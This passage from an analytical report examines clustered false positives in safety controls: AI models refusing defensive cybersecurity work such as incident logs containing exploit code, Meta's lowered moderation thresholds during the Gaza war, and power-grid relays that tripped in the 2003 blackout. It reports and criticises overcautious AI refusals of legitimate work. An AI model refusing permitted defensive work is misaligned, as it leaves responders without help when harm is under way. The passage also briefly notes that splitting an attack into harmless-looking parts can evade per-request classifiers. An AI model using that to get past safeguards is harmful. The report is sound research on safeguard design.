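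If all three models refuse requests with similar meanings, the content of a request is a strong coupling factor between them. The embedding classifier did fairly well without knowing which model had replied, which suggests that they do. But Claude probably produced more than half of the refusals, so the classifier may mostly have learned which requests Claude refuses.

### Errors in the count

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching the replies for phrases such as "I'm unable to". Some of the phrases they used, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", might well appear in a helpful answer about malware. Three authors also labeled 200 replies by hand. The automatic method matched their majority verdict 80% of the time, but it flagged 50% of the sample as refusals, compared with 35% for the human labelers.

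These figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged replies were not refusals and that 5 of the 100 unflagged ones were. They don't show that the published rates are upper bounds, although Campbell and colleagues infer that they are. The method flagged half of the sample but only 12.2% of the full dataset, so flagged replies were heavily overrepresented in the sample. If the same error rates hold throughout the dataset, about 100 of the 291 replies counted as refusals were answers, and about 100 of the 2,099 counted as answers were refusals, so the overall refusal rate would stay near 12%.

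The breakdown by task is less reliable than the total because the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks. Good answers about malware or insecure settings warn about dangerous things, so the method probably over-counts refusals most in malware analysis and system hardening, the two tasks with the highest rates. It is also surprising that hardening ranks first, since securing a server's settings sounds less like an attack than taking malware apart. Campbell and colleagues don't give the number of prompts per task, so 43.8% could be as few as seven refusals in sixteen prompts.

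It's also uncertain what counted as a refusal. The paper pools outright refusals, polite deflections and advice too vague to use. But Campbell (2026) writes in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on Scale's website, that the 12.2% covers only outright refusals and that including vague replies would raise it. Either way, a search for set phrases would miss most vague advice.

### Active incidents

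The published results don't compare refusal rates in emergencies with rates at other times, which is the comparison that matters most for clustering. Campbell and colleagues labeled each prompt by whether it concerned an active incident, prevention or the aftermath, but they didn't publish refusal rates by label. The dataset also doesn't cover an ordinary week, since all the prompts come from the contest.

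Campbell writes that models "appeared somewhat more willing to respond" when defenders described damage already under way, but that the benefit vanished once attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization appeared. He gives no figures. If he is right, telling a model about an emergency and showing it the evidence have opposite effects. A responder who writes "we've been breached, what should we do first?" might be refused slightly less often than usual, while one who pastes in the intruder's code is refused more often. The net change in refusals during an emergency then depends on how many requests contain such material, which nobody has counted.

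The researchers also say they compared each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but they report no result. The study therefore can't show whether refusals hurt the students' performance.

### Why log analysis passed here and failed at Hugging Face

None of the students' log-analysis prompts counted as refused, whereas the Claude models largely refused log analysis at Hugging Face. Much of the difference comes from how Campbell and colleagues sorted the prompts. They searched for words typical of each task in a fixed order, with log analysis last, so a request to find malware in a log counted as malware analysis. A log request that mentioned an exploit, a breach or a password also went into another category. The remaining prompts seem to have been mostly about searching and parsing logs, with nothing alarming in them.

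Hugging Face's requests included exploit code, so under the same sorting rules many of them would have counted as malware analysis or vulnerability assessment. The 2024 models refused 34.3% of malware analysis requests and 22.7% of vulnerability assessment requests, so the zero refusal rate is reassuring only for routine logs.

Anthropic did not intend its classifiers to block this work. When it returned Claude Fable 5 to general use in July 2026, it published a list of cybersecurity uses in four tiers, from prohibited to benign. Log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering are all in the benign tier. Anthropic says that blocks of benign uses are likely to be false positives caused by a "safety margin", under which a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Log analysis can therefore be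 blocked when the log contains live exploit code, because the request doesn't look clearly safe.

### Measurements on current models

The models in the competition study are two years old. The nearest current equivalent is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. That model's cyber safeguards use a probe that reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a separate language model that then helps decide whether to block the conversation.

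Anthropic measured false refusals by sampling cyber-related traffic from two older Claude models and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The company acknowledges that it chose a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

This is useful evidence that false refusals have fallen since Fable 5, but it mixes routine work with emergencies. The method could also miss the worst cases. If the language model that picks the defensive sessions shares the safeguards' tendency to mistake pasted attack code for an attack, it will discard the sessions most likely to be blocked.

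Other published figures measure something different from false refusals:

- Anthropic's June estimate for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so it is only a ceiling on the share of sessions with a false refusal.
- Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is a measure of lost performance, since an older model takes over flagged requests and can still complete some of them.
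- Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before.

Even a 55% drop in an average is possible without any improvement in emergencies. In the earlier two-state example, cutting the normal rate from 2% to about 0.6% would lower the average by 55% and leave the emergency rate at 50%.

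OpenAI's evidence is less specific to security. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but those tests covered sensitive topics in general and ran without the classifiers used in the public product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity as cyber misuse. OpenAI also trained Astra to be able to refuse more kinds of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If pasting attack code all day can get a responder flagged, refusals would become more common as the incident went on.

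### Judging a request by its content

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose that providers ignore what users say about their purpose and judge what the answer would do. Most of the researchers work at Irregular, an AI security company. They describe a request to search a company's cloud storage for credential files, download them and erase the access logs. Three leading models refused the request when it followed an openly malicious introduction, but complied when the introduction was different.

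The framework rates each request on five properties. To see how it would treat an emergency, take a request like Hugging Face's: "This log holds the commands an intruder ran on our servers. Rebuild the timeline and list every credential the intruder touched." One reasonable set of ratings is:

| Property | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none, since the recorded attack is over |
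| Offensive risk | The harm to expect if the user is malicious | Medium, since working credentials could open other systems |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Practitioner, about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | Quite uncommon |

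The complexity and benefit ratings closely follow Linder and colleagues, who list complex incident response as practitioner-level work and rate a request to find intrusion attempts in a network log as a significant benefit. The contribution rating is more debatable, because a thief could use the same answer to sort through stolen data.

They also sketch three example policies, without recommending any of them. A request to review a company's domain-name settings has the same five ratings as the log request, and two of the policies allow it. The most restrictive policy refuses it because the risk is above low. So the framework could permit Hugging Face's request without allowing all hacking. Under it, the exploit code in the log would matter only if it changed what the answer contributed to an attack.

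Expected frequency is a poor criterion for judging requests made in emergencies. Linder and colleagues include it because refusing a common request inconveniences more people and because rarity is a weak sign of malice, though they note that much legitimate work is also rare. In their tables, when two requests match on the other four properties, the middle policy can allow the common one and refuse the uncommon one. Requests that responders make only during a breach are uncommon by definition. A provider could correct for this by estimating how often legitimate users make such requests during an incident.

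The framework is still a proposal, and no one has measured its effect on false refusals. Human experts assigned the ratings and sometimes disagreed. A provider would need software to rate millions of requests, and that software could misclassify a pasted exploit as a request to write one. The framework also rates each request separately, so an attacker can split an attack into parts that look harmless.

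### A study of refusals in and out of emergencies

A study could make the missing comparison by following the same security teams through ordinary weeks and incidents. Researchers should use the teams' incident records to tell which prompts were sent during an incident, because a hurried responder may paste in a log without mentioning that anything is wrong. They would then send each prompt several times to every service the team could use, with the normal classifiers and account rules in place. This would give the joint refusal rate for ordinary weeks and for incidents, and the repeated attempts would separate firm refusals from chance ones. To protect the teams, the researchers could replace real credentials with dummies of the same format.

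An experiment within the study would separate the effect of including raw attack material from the effect of mentioning an emergency. Where the task allows, each prompt would have four versions, with or without the material and with or without a sentence saying that an attack is under way. If Campbell's impression is right, the material should raise the refusal rate and the sentence should lower it slightly.

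Security professionals who haven't seen the replies should judge whether each request is legitimate and how much harm a delay would cause. The prompts should also include some from attackers posing as responders, because otherwise a service could get a perfect score by refusing nothing.

Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 12% to 18% would take about 550 prompts in each state, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. In practice the study would need more prompts, drawn from many incidents, because prompts from the same incident resemble each other. Simulated incidents are easier to get than real ones, and the student competition could supply them if its organizers also recorded what the same teams asked while preparing.

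## Meta's lowered moderation thresholds after 7 October 2023

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the emergency changed what responders had to show the models. Errors can also cluster because an operator responds to an emergency by making a control stricter. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set its software to remove posts from Israel and Gaza on weaker evidence than before, just when people there had urgent reasons to post.

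Meta was moderating public posts rather than answering requests to an AI model, but both tasks can go wrong in two similar ways. Removing a legitimate post corresponds to a false refusal, and leaving up a post that breaks the rules corresponds to missed misuse.

### Scores and thresholds

Like the classifiers in AI services, a moderation classifier uses a score and a threshold. The score estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, and the software removes posts that score above the threshold. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), its systems remove posts proactively when there is "an extremely high likelihood of violation", which implies a high threshold.

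A lower threshold misses fewer violations but removes more legitimate posts. The extra removals tend to be wrong more often than removals above the old threshold, because the posts have lower scores.

This example uses invented numbers. In an ordinary week, a platform receives 1,000 posts that break a rule and 1,000 legitimate posts that look similar, such as news footage of a shooting. All other posts score too low to be removed. With the threshold at 80%, the classifier removes 60% of the violations and 5% of the similar legitimate posts. At 40%, it removes 80% of the violations and 20% of the similar legitimate posts. In a crisis, both kinds of post become ten times as common.

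| Invented numbers | Violations removed | Violations missed | Legitimate posts removed | Share of removals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week, threshold 80% | 600 | 400 | 50 | 7.7% |
| Ordinary week, threshold 40% | 800 | 200 | 200 | 20% |
| Crisis, threshold 80% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 7.7% |
| Crisis, threshold 40% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold during the crisis removes another 2,000 violations and another 1,500 legitimate posts, so about 43% of the extra removals are mistaken. The crisis alone multiplies the number of mistaken removals by ten and the lower threshold alone multiplies it by four, so together they multiply it by forty, from 50 to 2,000.

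An operator who tracked only the share of removals that were mistaken would miss the effect of the crisis, because at the old threshold that share stays at 7.7% even when ten times as many legitimate posts are removed.

### What Meta changed

Much of what is known comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In December 2023 the Board ruled on two wrongly removed videos. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* reports that Meta had lowered its threshold for removing violent and graphic content, and *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports the same for hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying. The changes applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. Meta intended them to be temporary but had not restored the old thresholds by December 11, more than nine weeks after the attack.

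The Board gave no figures. The best-known ones come from the Wall Street Journal and concern comments on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023) reported that managers strengthened the filters after the attack. When hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, managers strengthened the filters again in those territories only. Ynetnews' summary of the Journal's reporting, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, says the threshold fell from 80% to 40% in the region and then to 25% for Palestinians. These figures may not apply to graphic videos, which have a separate classifier.

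Meta also tried to limit the damage from mistakes. It normally records a strike against an account when it removes a post, and repeated strikes can lead to a suspension. It withheld these strikes when its software removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to break the rules.

Meta said that in the three days after the attack it removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content, over seven times the earlier daily rate (UPI, 2023). The amount of violent content had also surged, so the increase doesn't show how much stricter Meta had become.

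### Meta's reasons

Meta was trying to stop hateful and harassing comments, including ones that mocked murdered and kidnapped Israelis. It also feared that people would use hostage videos to celebrate Hamas. The Oversight Board notes that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad broadcast videos throughout the first week and there were grave fears of livestreamed executions. Meta had too few human reviewers to be sure of catching such material, so it accepted more mistaken removals to miss less of it.

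A Meta spokesperson defended the 25% threshold by saying that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so Meta needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* quotes an engineer's internal warning that the change could be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta wanted similar amounts of hateful content to remain in each region, but the lower threshold meant that a Palestinian's comment could disappear at a score that would have let an Israeli's comment stay up.

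A statistical argument also supports lowering a threshold in a crisis. If a classifier's scores are accurate in ordinary times, posts that score 80% include four violations for every legitimate post, and posts that score 40% include two violations for every three legitimate posts. If violations then become six times as common relative to the legitimate posts that resemble them, posts that score 40% will include twelve violations for every three legitimate posts, or four to one. A 40% score during the crisis is therefore as good a reason for removal as an 80% score was before it. To justify a 25% threshold in the same way, violations would have to become twelve times as common.

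Ynetnews reports a five- to tenfold increase in comments, apparently meaning hateful ones. That could justify the 40% threshold if legitimate comments of a similar tone had barely increased, but a war gives people many reasons to write angry comments that break no rules. The 25% threshold is harder to defend without evidence of a larger surge from the Palestinian territories. Justifying either threshold this way also requires that the scores were accurate to begin with, but Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell reported that Meta's tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic.

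### The two videos

The Al-Shifa video, posted on Instagram in November, showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. Its caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video under a rule against graphic content, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

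After the Oversight Board took up the case, Meta conceded that it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited. Even if it did, Meta said, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. The Board criticized Meta for not having a person review either the removal or the appeal.

An appeal should work as a backup for the first decision, but if both depend on the same classifier, they share its mistakes and the beta factor is close to 1.

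The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the removal, but the high confidence reported at the appeal suggests that the video might have been removed under the old threshold too.

The hostage video has even less to do with thresholds. It showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, and a Facebook user shared it about a week after the attack to condemn Hamas. Meta's rules banned footage of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, whatever the reason for sharing it. Meta had added a copy of the video to a bank of known videos so that its software could remove any match.

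The Oversight Board considered this ban initially justified, but hostages' families later began sharing such footage to campaign for the hostages' release. People now had a legitimate reason to post the same videos, which matching software can't detect. Meta began allowing hostage footage around October 20, but only from accounts in cross-check, a program that gives selected users extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on November 16 and announced the change on December 5. The Board found that Meta had responded too slowly.

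### What the Board wanted in a crisis

In a statement quoted by PBS, Meta pointed out that the Board had made no recommendations in these decisions. The Board did repeat several earlier recommendations and explain what it expected of Meta.

The Oversight Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it rejected a policy of removing graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes whenever there is doubt. Such posts can contain information that people nearby need for their safety. The Board wanted Meta to be ready to allow them quickly, behind warning screens, and to keep recommending them to adults. It said withholding account strikes helped but was not enough.

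The Board also repeated its call for a transparent framework for moderation in crises. It said Meta should announce temporary exceptions and how long they will last, and tell users when software has removed their posts. It also urged Meta to publish how many automated removals it makes under each rule and what share it reverses after human review. Reversal rates from before and after a threshold change would give outsiders at least a rough idea of how the change affected wrongful removals, although the rates would not count mistakes that no human reviewed.

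### The cases Human Rights Watch collected

In December 2023 the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch published an analysis of 1,050 cases in which it judged that Meta had wrongly suppressed posts or accounts. It had asked the public for examples in English, Arabic and Hebrew, and excluded reports that lacked evidence or might involve incitement. All but one of the 1,050 cases concerned peaceful support for Palestinians. For example, Meta cited its bullying rules when it removed a comment asking how anyone could justify "the killing of babies and innocent civilians".

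These cases are good evidence that Meta made many mistakes. As Human Rights Watch acknowledges, people chose to send in their cases, so the sample doesn't necessarily reflect the overall pattern of removals. It therefore can't establish how often Meta made mistakes, or how much more often it made them about Palestinian posts than about Israeli ones.

The cases are also weak evidence about the lowered thresholds. The posts came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, while the changes the Board described applied only to Israel and Gaza. Meta most often cited its rule against spam, which is not among the rules whose thresholds the Board said Meta had lowered.

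Human Rights Watch also found more than 300 cases in which users could not appeal, often because the appeal button was missing or did not work. The National (2023) reported that daily appeals to the Oversight Board related to the Middle East and North Africa nearly tripled. Some of that rise may reflect an increase in posting.

### Crisis rules and automated enforcement since 2025

Meta later told the BBC that it had reversed the changes it made at the start of the war, but did not say when. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a general loosening of moderation. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes his promise to tune the filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Meta would also stop scanning for less serious violations and wait for users to report them.

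Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta had also relaxed its rules on hate speech, so the higher thresholds account for only part of the drop.

Meta still has special rules for emergencies, which it calls the Crisis Policy Protocol. The Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025) describes how Meta used the protocol after designating Syria a crisis in December 2024. Meta first tightened some rules, for example by removing calls for civilians to take up arms. In February 2025 it loosened another, allowing users to share official statements by Syria's new president, whom it still listed as a dangerous individual. But it kept this guidance secret, so users could not know what they were allowed to post.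 The Board recommended that Meta add further ways to loosen rules or suspend strikes during a conflict to the protocol, and announce each use.

Meta has meanwhile expanded automation. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual switch to more advanced AI systems, partly to respond faster to events. Meta says people will still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but it does not say this about appeals over a single post, the kind that failed in the Al-Shifa case.

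In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for removing accounts of the American protest movement No Kings and for wrongly restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It said that during elections and political tension, Meta tends both to suppress legitimate speech and to leave up harmful posts. The Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* describes one such harmful post, which Meta left up without the label the Board thought it needed.

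### Changed inputs and a changed control

Mistaken removals can rise in an emergency even if the threshold stays the same. In February 2026 two Instagram users posted videos of people killed or badly injured during Iran's crackdown on protesters, one from a hospital and the other from a morgue. Meta wrongly removed both under its rules on graphic content and restored them after the Oversight Board asked about them. The Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) mentions no change of threshold. The removals more likely happened because the crackdown led people to post more of the material that Meta's systems already handled badly.

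The user who posted the morgue video said it was meant to help people find the bodies of their relatives. The Board noted that such posts are most useful in the hours and days after an event, so restoring them later does only limited good.

When the control changes, by contrast, the software may remove a post that it would have left up the week before. The two effects can occur together, but an operator can separate them by running the same posts, from before and during the emergency, through both the old and new settings. If the new settings remove more legitimate posts from the earlier sample than the old ones do, the control has become stricter. The inputs have changed if the old settings remove a larger share of legitimate posts from the emergency than from ordinary times.

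The remedies differ too. Because the company chose to lower the threshold, it can announce the change, set an end date and reverse it. When errors come from a change in inputs that nobody chose, like the refusals in the student cyber defense competition, correcting them requires a better control or a suitable fallback. In the extreme case, a government can take a model away, as with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

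When a company tightens its controls, only its own services are affected, unless the same pressure leads its competitors to tighten theirs. After the October 7 attack, the European commissioner Thierry Breton wrote to the heads of several major platforms about illegal content and disinformation. Human Rights Watch quotes his demand that Meta be "very vigilant" but doesn't report whether other platforms lowered their thresholds. If several had, users would have found them all stricter at the same time, even though the companies used different software. Refusals could rise across AI providers in the same way if officials pressed them all to tighten their cyber safeguards during a wave of attacks. Responders would then face stricter filters while submitting a larger amount of suspicious-looking material.

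## Power-grid relays that mistook stress for a fault

Meta chose to lower its thresholds, but in the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, the protective relays kept the same settings while conditions on the grid changed. Relays in Ohio and Michigan disconnected overloaded power lines as if they had short-circuited, which helped turn a problem around Cleveland and Akron into a blackout for about 50 million people. North American engineers responded by defining a specific emergency in a standard, and relays on major lines must now not trip under the load that emergency would produce.

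### How a distance relay works

A protective relay monitors a power line and opens circuit breakers to disconnect it when it detects a fault, usually a short circuit. The most common kind on transmission lines is the distance relay. It measures the voltage V and the current I at its own end of the line and divides one by the other:

Z = V / I

The result, Z, is called the apparent impedance. In normal operation it is high, because the current has to pass through customers' equipment. When a line touches a tree, current flows through the tree to the ground, and the wire between the relay and the tree is almost all that limits it. The voltage falls, the current surges and Z drops sharply. Z is lower when the fault is closer, which is why engineers call the device a distance relay.

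Heavy load also lowers Z, though less than a fault does. If voltage falls by 10% and current rises by 50% on a line with no fault, Z falls to 0.9 / 1.5, or 60% of its normal value.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that each relay covers three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and waits briefly. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and waits one or two seconds, so that it trips only if relays closer to a distant fault fail to act. But to detect distant faults, Zone 3 has to trip at higher impedances than the other zones, and those are closer to the impedance of a heavily loaded line.

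### The Sammis-Star trip

Starting at 3:05 p.m., an hour before the blackout, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines when they touched trees. Their load moved to smaller lines, which also began to fail. One of these carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. Two seconds later, at 4:05:57 p.m., the Sammis-Star line disconnected.

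The Sammis-Star line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage when its zone 3 relay disconnected it. The line had not touched anything, but the relay could not distinguish these conditions from a distant short circuit. The Task Force wrote, "The relay operated as it was designed to do."

The investigators modeled the voltage and current at the Star end of the line. Dividing one by the other shows how far the impedance had fallen, and how much it would have recovered if FirstEnergy had cut off 1,500 megawatts of customers' demand beforehand:

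| Condition | Voltage, % of nominal | Current, % of the line's rating | Apparent impedance, % of its full-load value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sammis-Star before it tripped | 90.8 | 120 | 76 |
| Sammis-Star with 1,500 megawatts cut off | 95.9 | 101 | 95 |

The trip cut the 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the southeast and pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Over the next five minutes, thirteen other important lines tripped in the same way, on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays that their owners had set to reach as far. The Task Force called these relays "the common mode of failure that accelerated the geographic spread of the cascade".

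The common-cause coupling factor was a shared method of detecting faults. The lines ran through the territory of several companies in two states, but separate ownership gave little protection because the relays all divided voltage by current and the whole region had low voltage and high current. The lines also affected one another, since each trip made the next more likely. AI services differ in this respect, because one model's refusal doesn't make another company's model more likely to classify the same request as dangerous.

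The Task Force concluded that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though it did not blame them for starting it. Without the trips, each line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 or 30 minutes before it sagged into something, and operators might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to notice the problem and cut demand. It is less certain that they would have used the time, because FirstEnergy's alarm system had failed that afternoon and the company had made no attempt to cut demand in the hour before Sammis-Star tripped.

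### Defects that only stress reveals

Engineers had described this kind of problem years earlier. *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies*, a technical report from the mid-1990s, defines a hidden failure as a defect that goes undetected until another event on the grid causes it to start a cascade. The defect can be a broken part, a wrong connection or an inappropriate setting.

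Phadke and Thorp's *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996) cites a study of major North American disturbances from 1984 to 1988, which found that relays were involved in 75% of them. Often a nearby fault or an overload exposed a defective relay, which then tripped when it shouldn't have. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005) note the same pattern in the western grid disturbances of summer 1996.

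Nothing in the Sammis-Star relay had broken, so it counts as a hidden failure only if its setting was a defect. A FirstEnergy vice president told investigators that the line had had no sustained outages in the previous two and a half years. That record is weak evidence of how the relay would behave under emergency load, just as the average refusal rate in the two-state model was weak evidence of the refusal rate in an emergency.

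Relay engineers choose settings that balance dependability (tripping for every real fault) against security (never tripping without one). *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States* (2021) attributes most hidden failures to a bias toward dependability. For a refusal layer, dependability corresponds to catching all misuse and security to avoiding false refusals.

The bias toward tripping makes sense on an ordinary day. A missed short circuit can destroy equipment, while an unnecessary trip usually does little harm because the power takes another route. In an emergency the other routes are already full, so an unnecessary trip does far more harm. False refusals also do more harm in an emergency. A provider that weighs them against missed harmful requests by the harm each does on an ordinary day will set its refusal layers too strictly for emergencies, even if it measures both error rates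 correctly.

Phadke and Thorp proposed finding the relays whose hidden failures would do the most damage and adding digital equipment to supervise them. A provider with limited testing time could likewise start with the tasks where a false refusal would do the most harm, such as attack-log analysis.

### The relay loadability standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, addressed the problem in its standard PRC-023. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the first version on March 18, 2010, according to its *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*, a later rule on relays that mistake swings in power flow for faults.

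PRC-023 requires that relays not limit how much load a line can carry or interfere with operators' efforts to save the system. They must also still detect every fault. Owners check each relay against a specified emergency, with voltage at 85% of nominal and current lagging 30 degrees behind voltage. They can choose from a list of criteria for the current, of which these are the most general:

- The relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a period of about four hours.
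- If the line has a 15-minute rating, the relay must not trip at or below 115% of that.
- The relay must not trip at or below 115% of the most power that the line could theoretically transfer.

The first two criteria give operators time to act. An overloaded line heats up and sags over many minutes, so a person can usually deal with it, whereas a short circuit needs a response within a fraction of a second. The 15-minute rating needs a smaller margin because it already describes a short emergency. Under the third criterion, load can't trip the relay because the relay tolerates more power than the line can deliver.

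The 30-degree lag represents a grid under strain. Long lines and motors need reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work, and a large reactive flow makes the current lag further behind the voltage. The lag is usually much greater than 30 degrees in a short circuit on a high-voltage line. Distance relays generally reach furthest at the angle typical of short circuits, so extra reactive flow makes a heavy load look more like a fault to the relay. The reactive flow on the Sammis-Star line was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day.

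Under the first criterion, the highest impedance at which a relay may trip at that angle is just below

0.85 × V / (√3 × 1.5 × I)

where V is the line's nominal voltage and I is its rated current. The √3 comes from the three-phase design of the grid. A 345-kilovolt line rated at 2,000 amperes gives about 56 ohms, compared with about 100 ohms at full load. The relay must therefore tolerate an impedance of 57% of the full-load value, because 0.85 / 1.5 = 0.57.

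Sammis-Star tripped when its impedance was about 76% of the full-load value, so a relay that met this criterion would probably have kept the line connected. This comparison ignores the exact angle and depends on which emergency rating is used. FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while its neighbor AEP and the regional coordinators used 1,076. Under the lower rating, the current was about 146% of the rated value, close to the limit of the test, although the impedance would still have been 62% of the full-load value.

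The standard does not cover every emergency. Three minutes after Sammis-Star, another Ohio line tripped on zone 3 with voltage at 80%, below the 85% used in the test. At that voltage, a relay that barely met the first criterion could trip at about 141% of rated current.

### A second measurement

On some long lines, no single impedance setting can both detect distant faults and ignore heavy load. A relay on such a line can also check the angle between current and voltage, and not trip when the angle is typical of load. Alternatively, relays at the two ends of the line can compare the current entering with the current leaving. The two currents are nearly equal under any load, but a short circuit on the line diverts current and makes them differ.

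The comparison needs a communication channel between the two ends of the line, and it detects faults only on that line, so it can't replace zone 3 as a backup for the next one. Some owners instead install duplicate protection at each substation, which reduces the need for a distant backup. The Task Force noted that many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on their larger lines. NERC's technical report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), found that companies had not consistently applied the protection technology available to slow or stop a cascade.

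### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

Protective disconnections also spread the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal in 2025, but the problem was high voltage rather than heavy load. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found no single root cause (*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026).

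Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32:57 p.m., as voltage was rising, a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more within the next two seconds. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that each disconnection reduced this absorption and pushed voltage higher, triggering more disconnections. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had opened because their protection detected that Spain was no longer in step with the rest of Europe, which suffered no significant disturbance.

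| | August 14, 2003 | April 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading that spread the cascade | Low voltage with high current | High voltage |
| Equipment disconnected early in the cascade | Mostly transmission lines | Generators |
| Effect on the rest of the grid | More current on other lines | Higher voltage at other generators |
| Accuracy of the reading | The relays indicated faults that did not exist | The voltage really was rising, but some equipment tripped too early |

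High voltage can damage equipment, and generators are allowed to disconnect above a limit, so many of the 2025 trips were not false alarms in the way that Sammis-Star's was. But some generators had limits lower than the rules required, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Enlit World, a trade publication, reports that some protection systems measured voltage away from the plant's grid connection, so their readings could differ from the voltage that the rules covered.

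Even correct settings left little margin. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, so the margin was zero or 5 kilovolts. The panel recommended that Spain keep to the usual European maximum of 420, which would widen the margin to 15 or 20.

As a last defense, both countries automatically cut off customers when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency. These systems worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage because it reduces the load on lines.

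Better relay settings alone might not have prevented the blackout. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that ineffective voltage control was the key phenomenon. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

The panel also wants grid operators to check protection settings and investigate every unexpected generator trip on ordinary days. A provider could likewise investigate ordinary false refusals. Refusing to explain one line of malicious code on an ordinary day does the user little harm, but an incident log may contain thousands of such lines.

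### Emergency tests for refusal layers

An AI provider could copy the structure of PRC-023 by defining an emergency in advance and requiring every new model and classifier to work in it. For cybersecurity, the test could use logs from past intrusions with the exploit code left in. The provider would limit both the rate of false refusals on responders' requests and the rate of missed misuse on real attackers' requests. The second limit corresponds to the rule that relays must still detect every fault.

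The relay standard specifies conditions worse than most lines ever experience, and it accounts for how long they last. A refusal test should likewise include logs with more hostile material than a typical incident produces. It should also run on the complete service for as long as an incident response might last, because account restrictions may begin only after hundreds of requests.

Passing a test would be weaker evidence for an AI service than for a relay. An engineer can calculate from a formula whether a relay will trip at a given voltage and current, but a provider can only try examples, and the next attack may use code unlike anything in the test. NERC can also publish its numbers safely because short circuits don't adapt to them. Attackers could use a detailed description of what gets past a classifier, so a provider would have to keep some of its test material secret.

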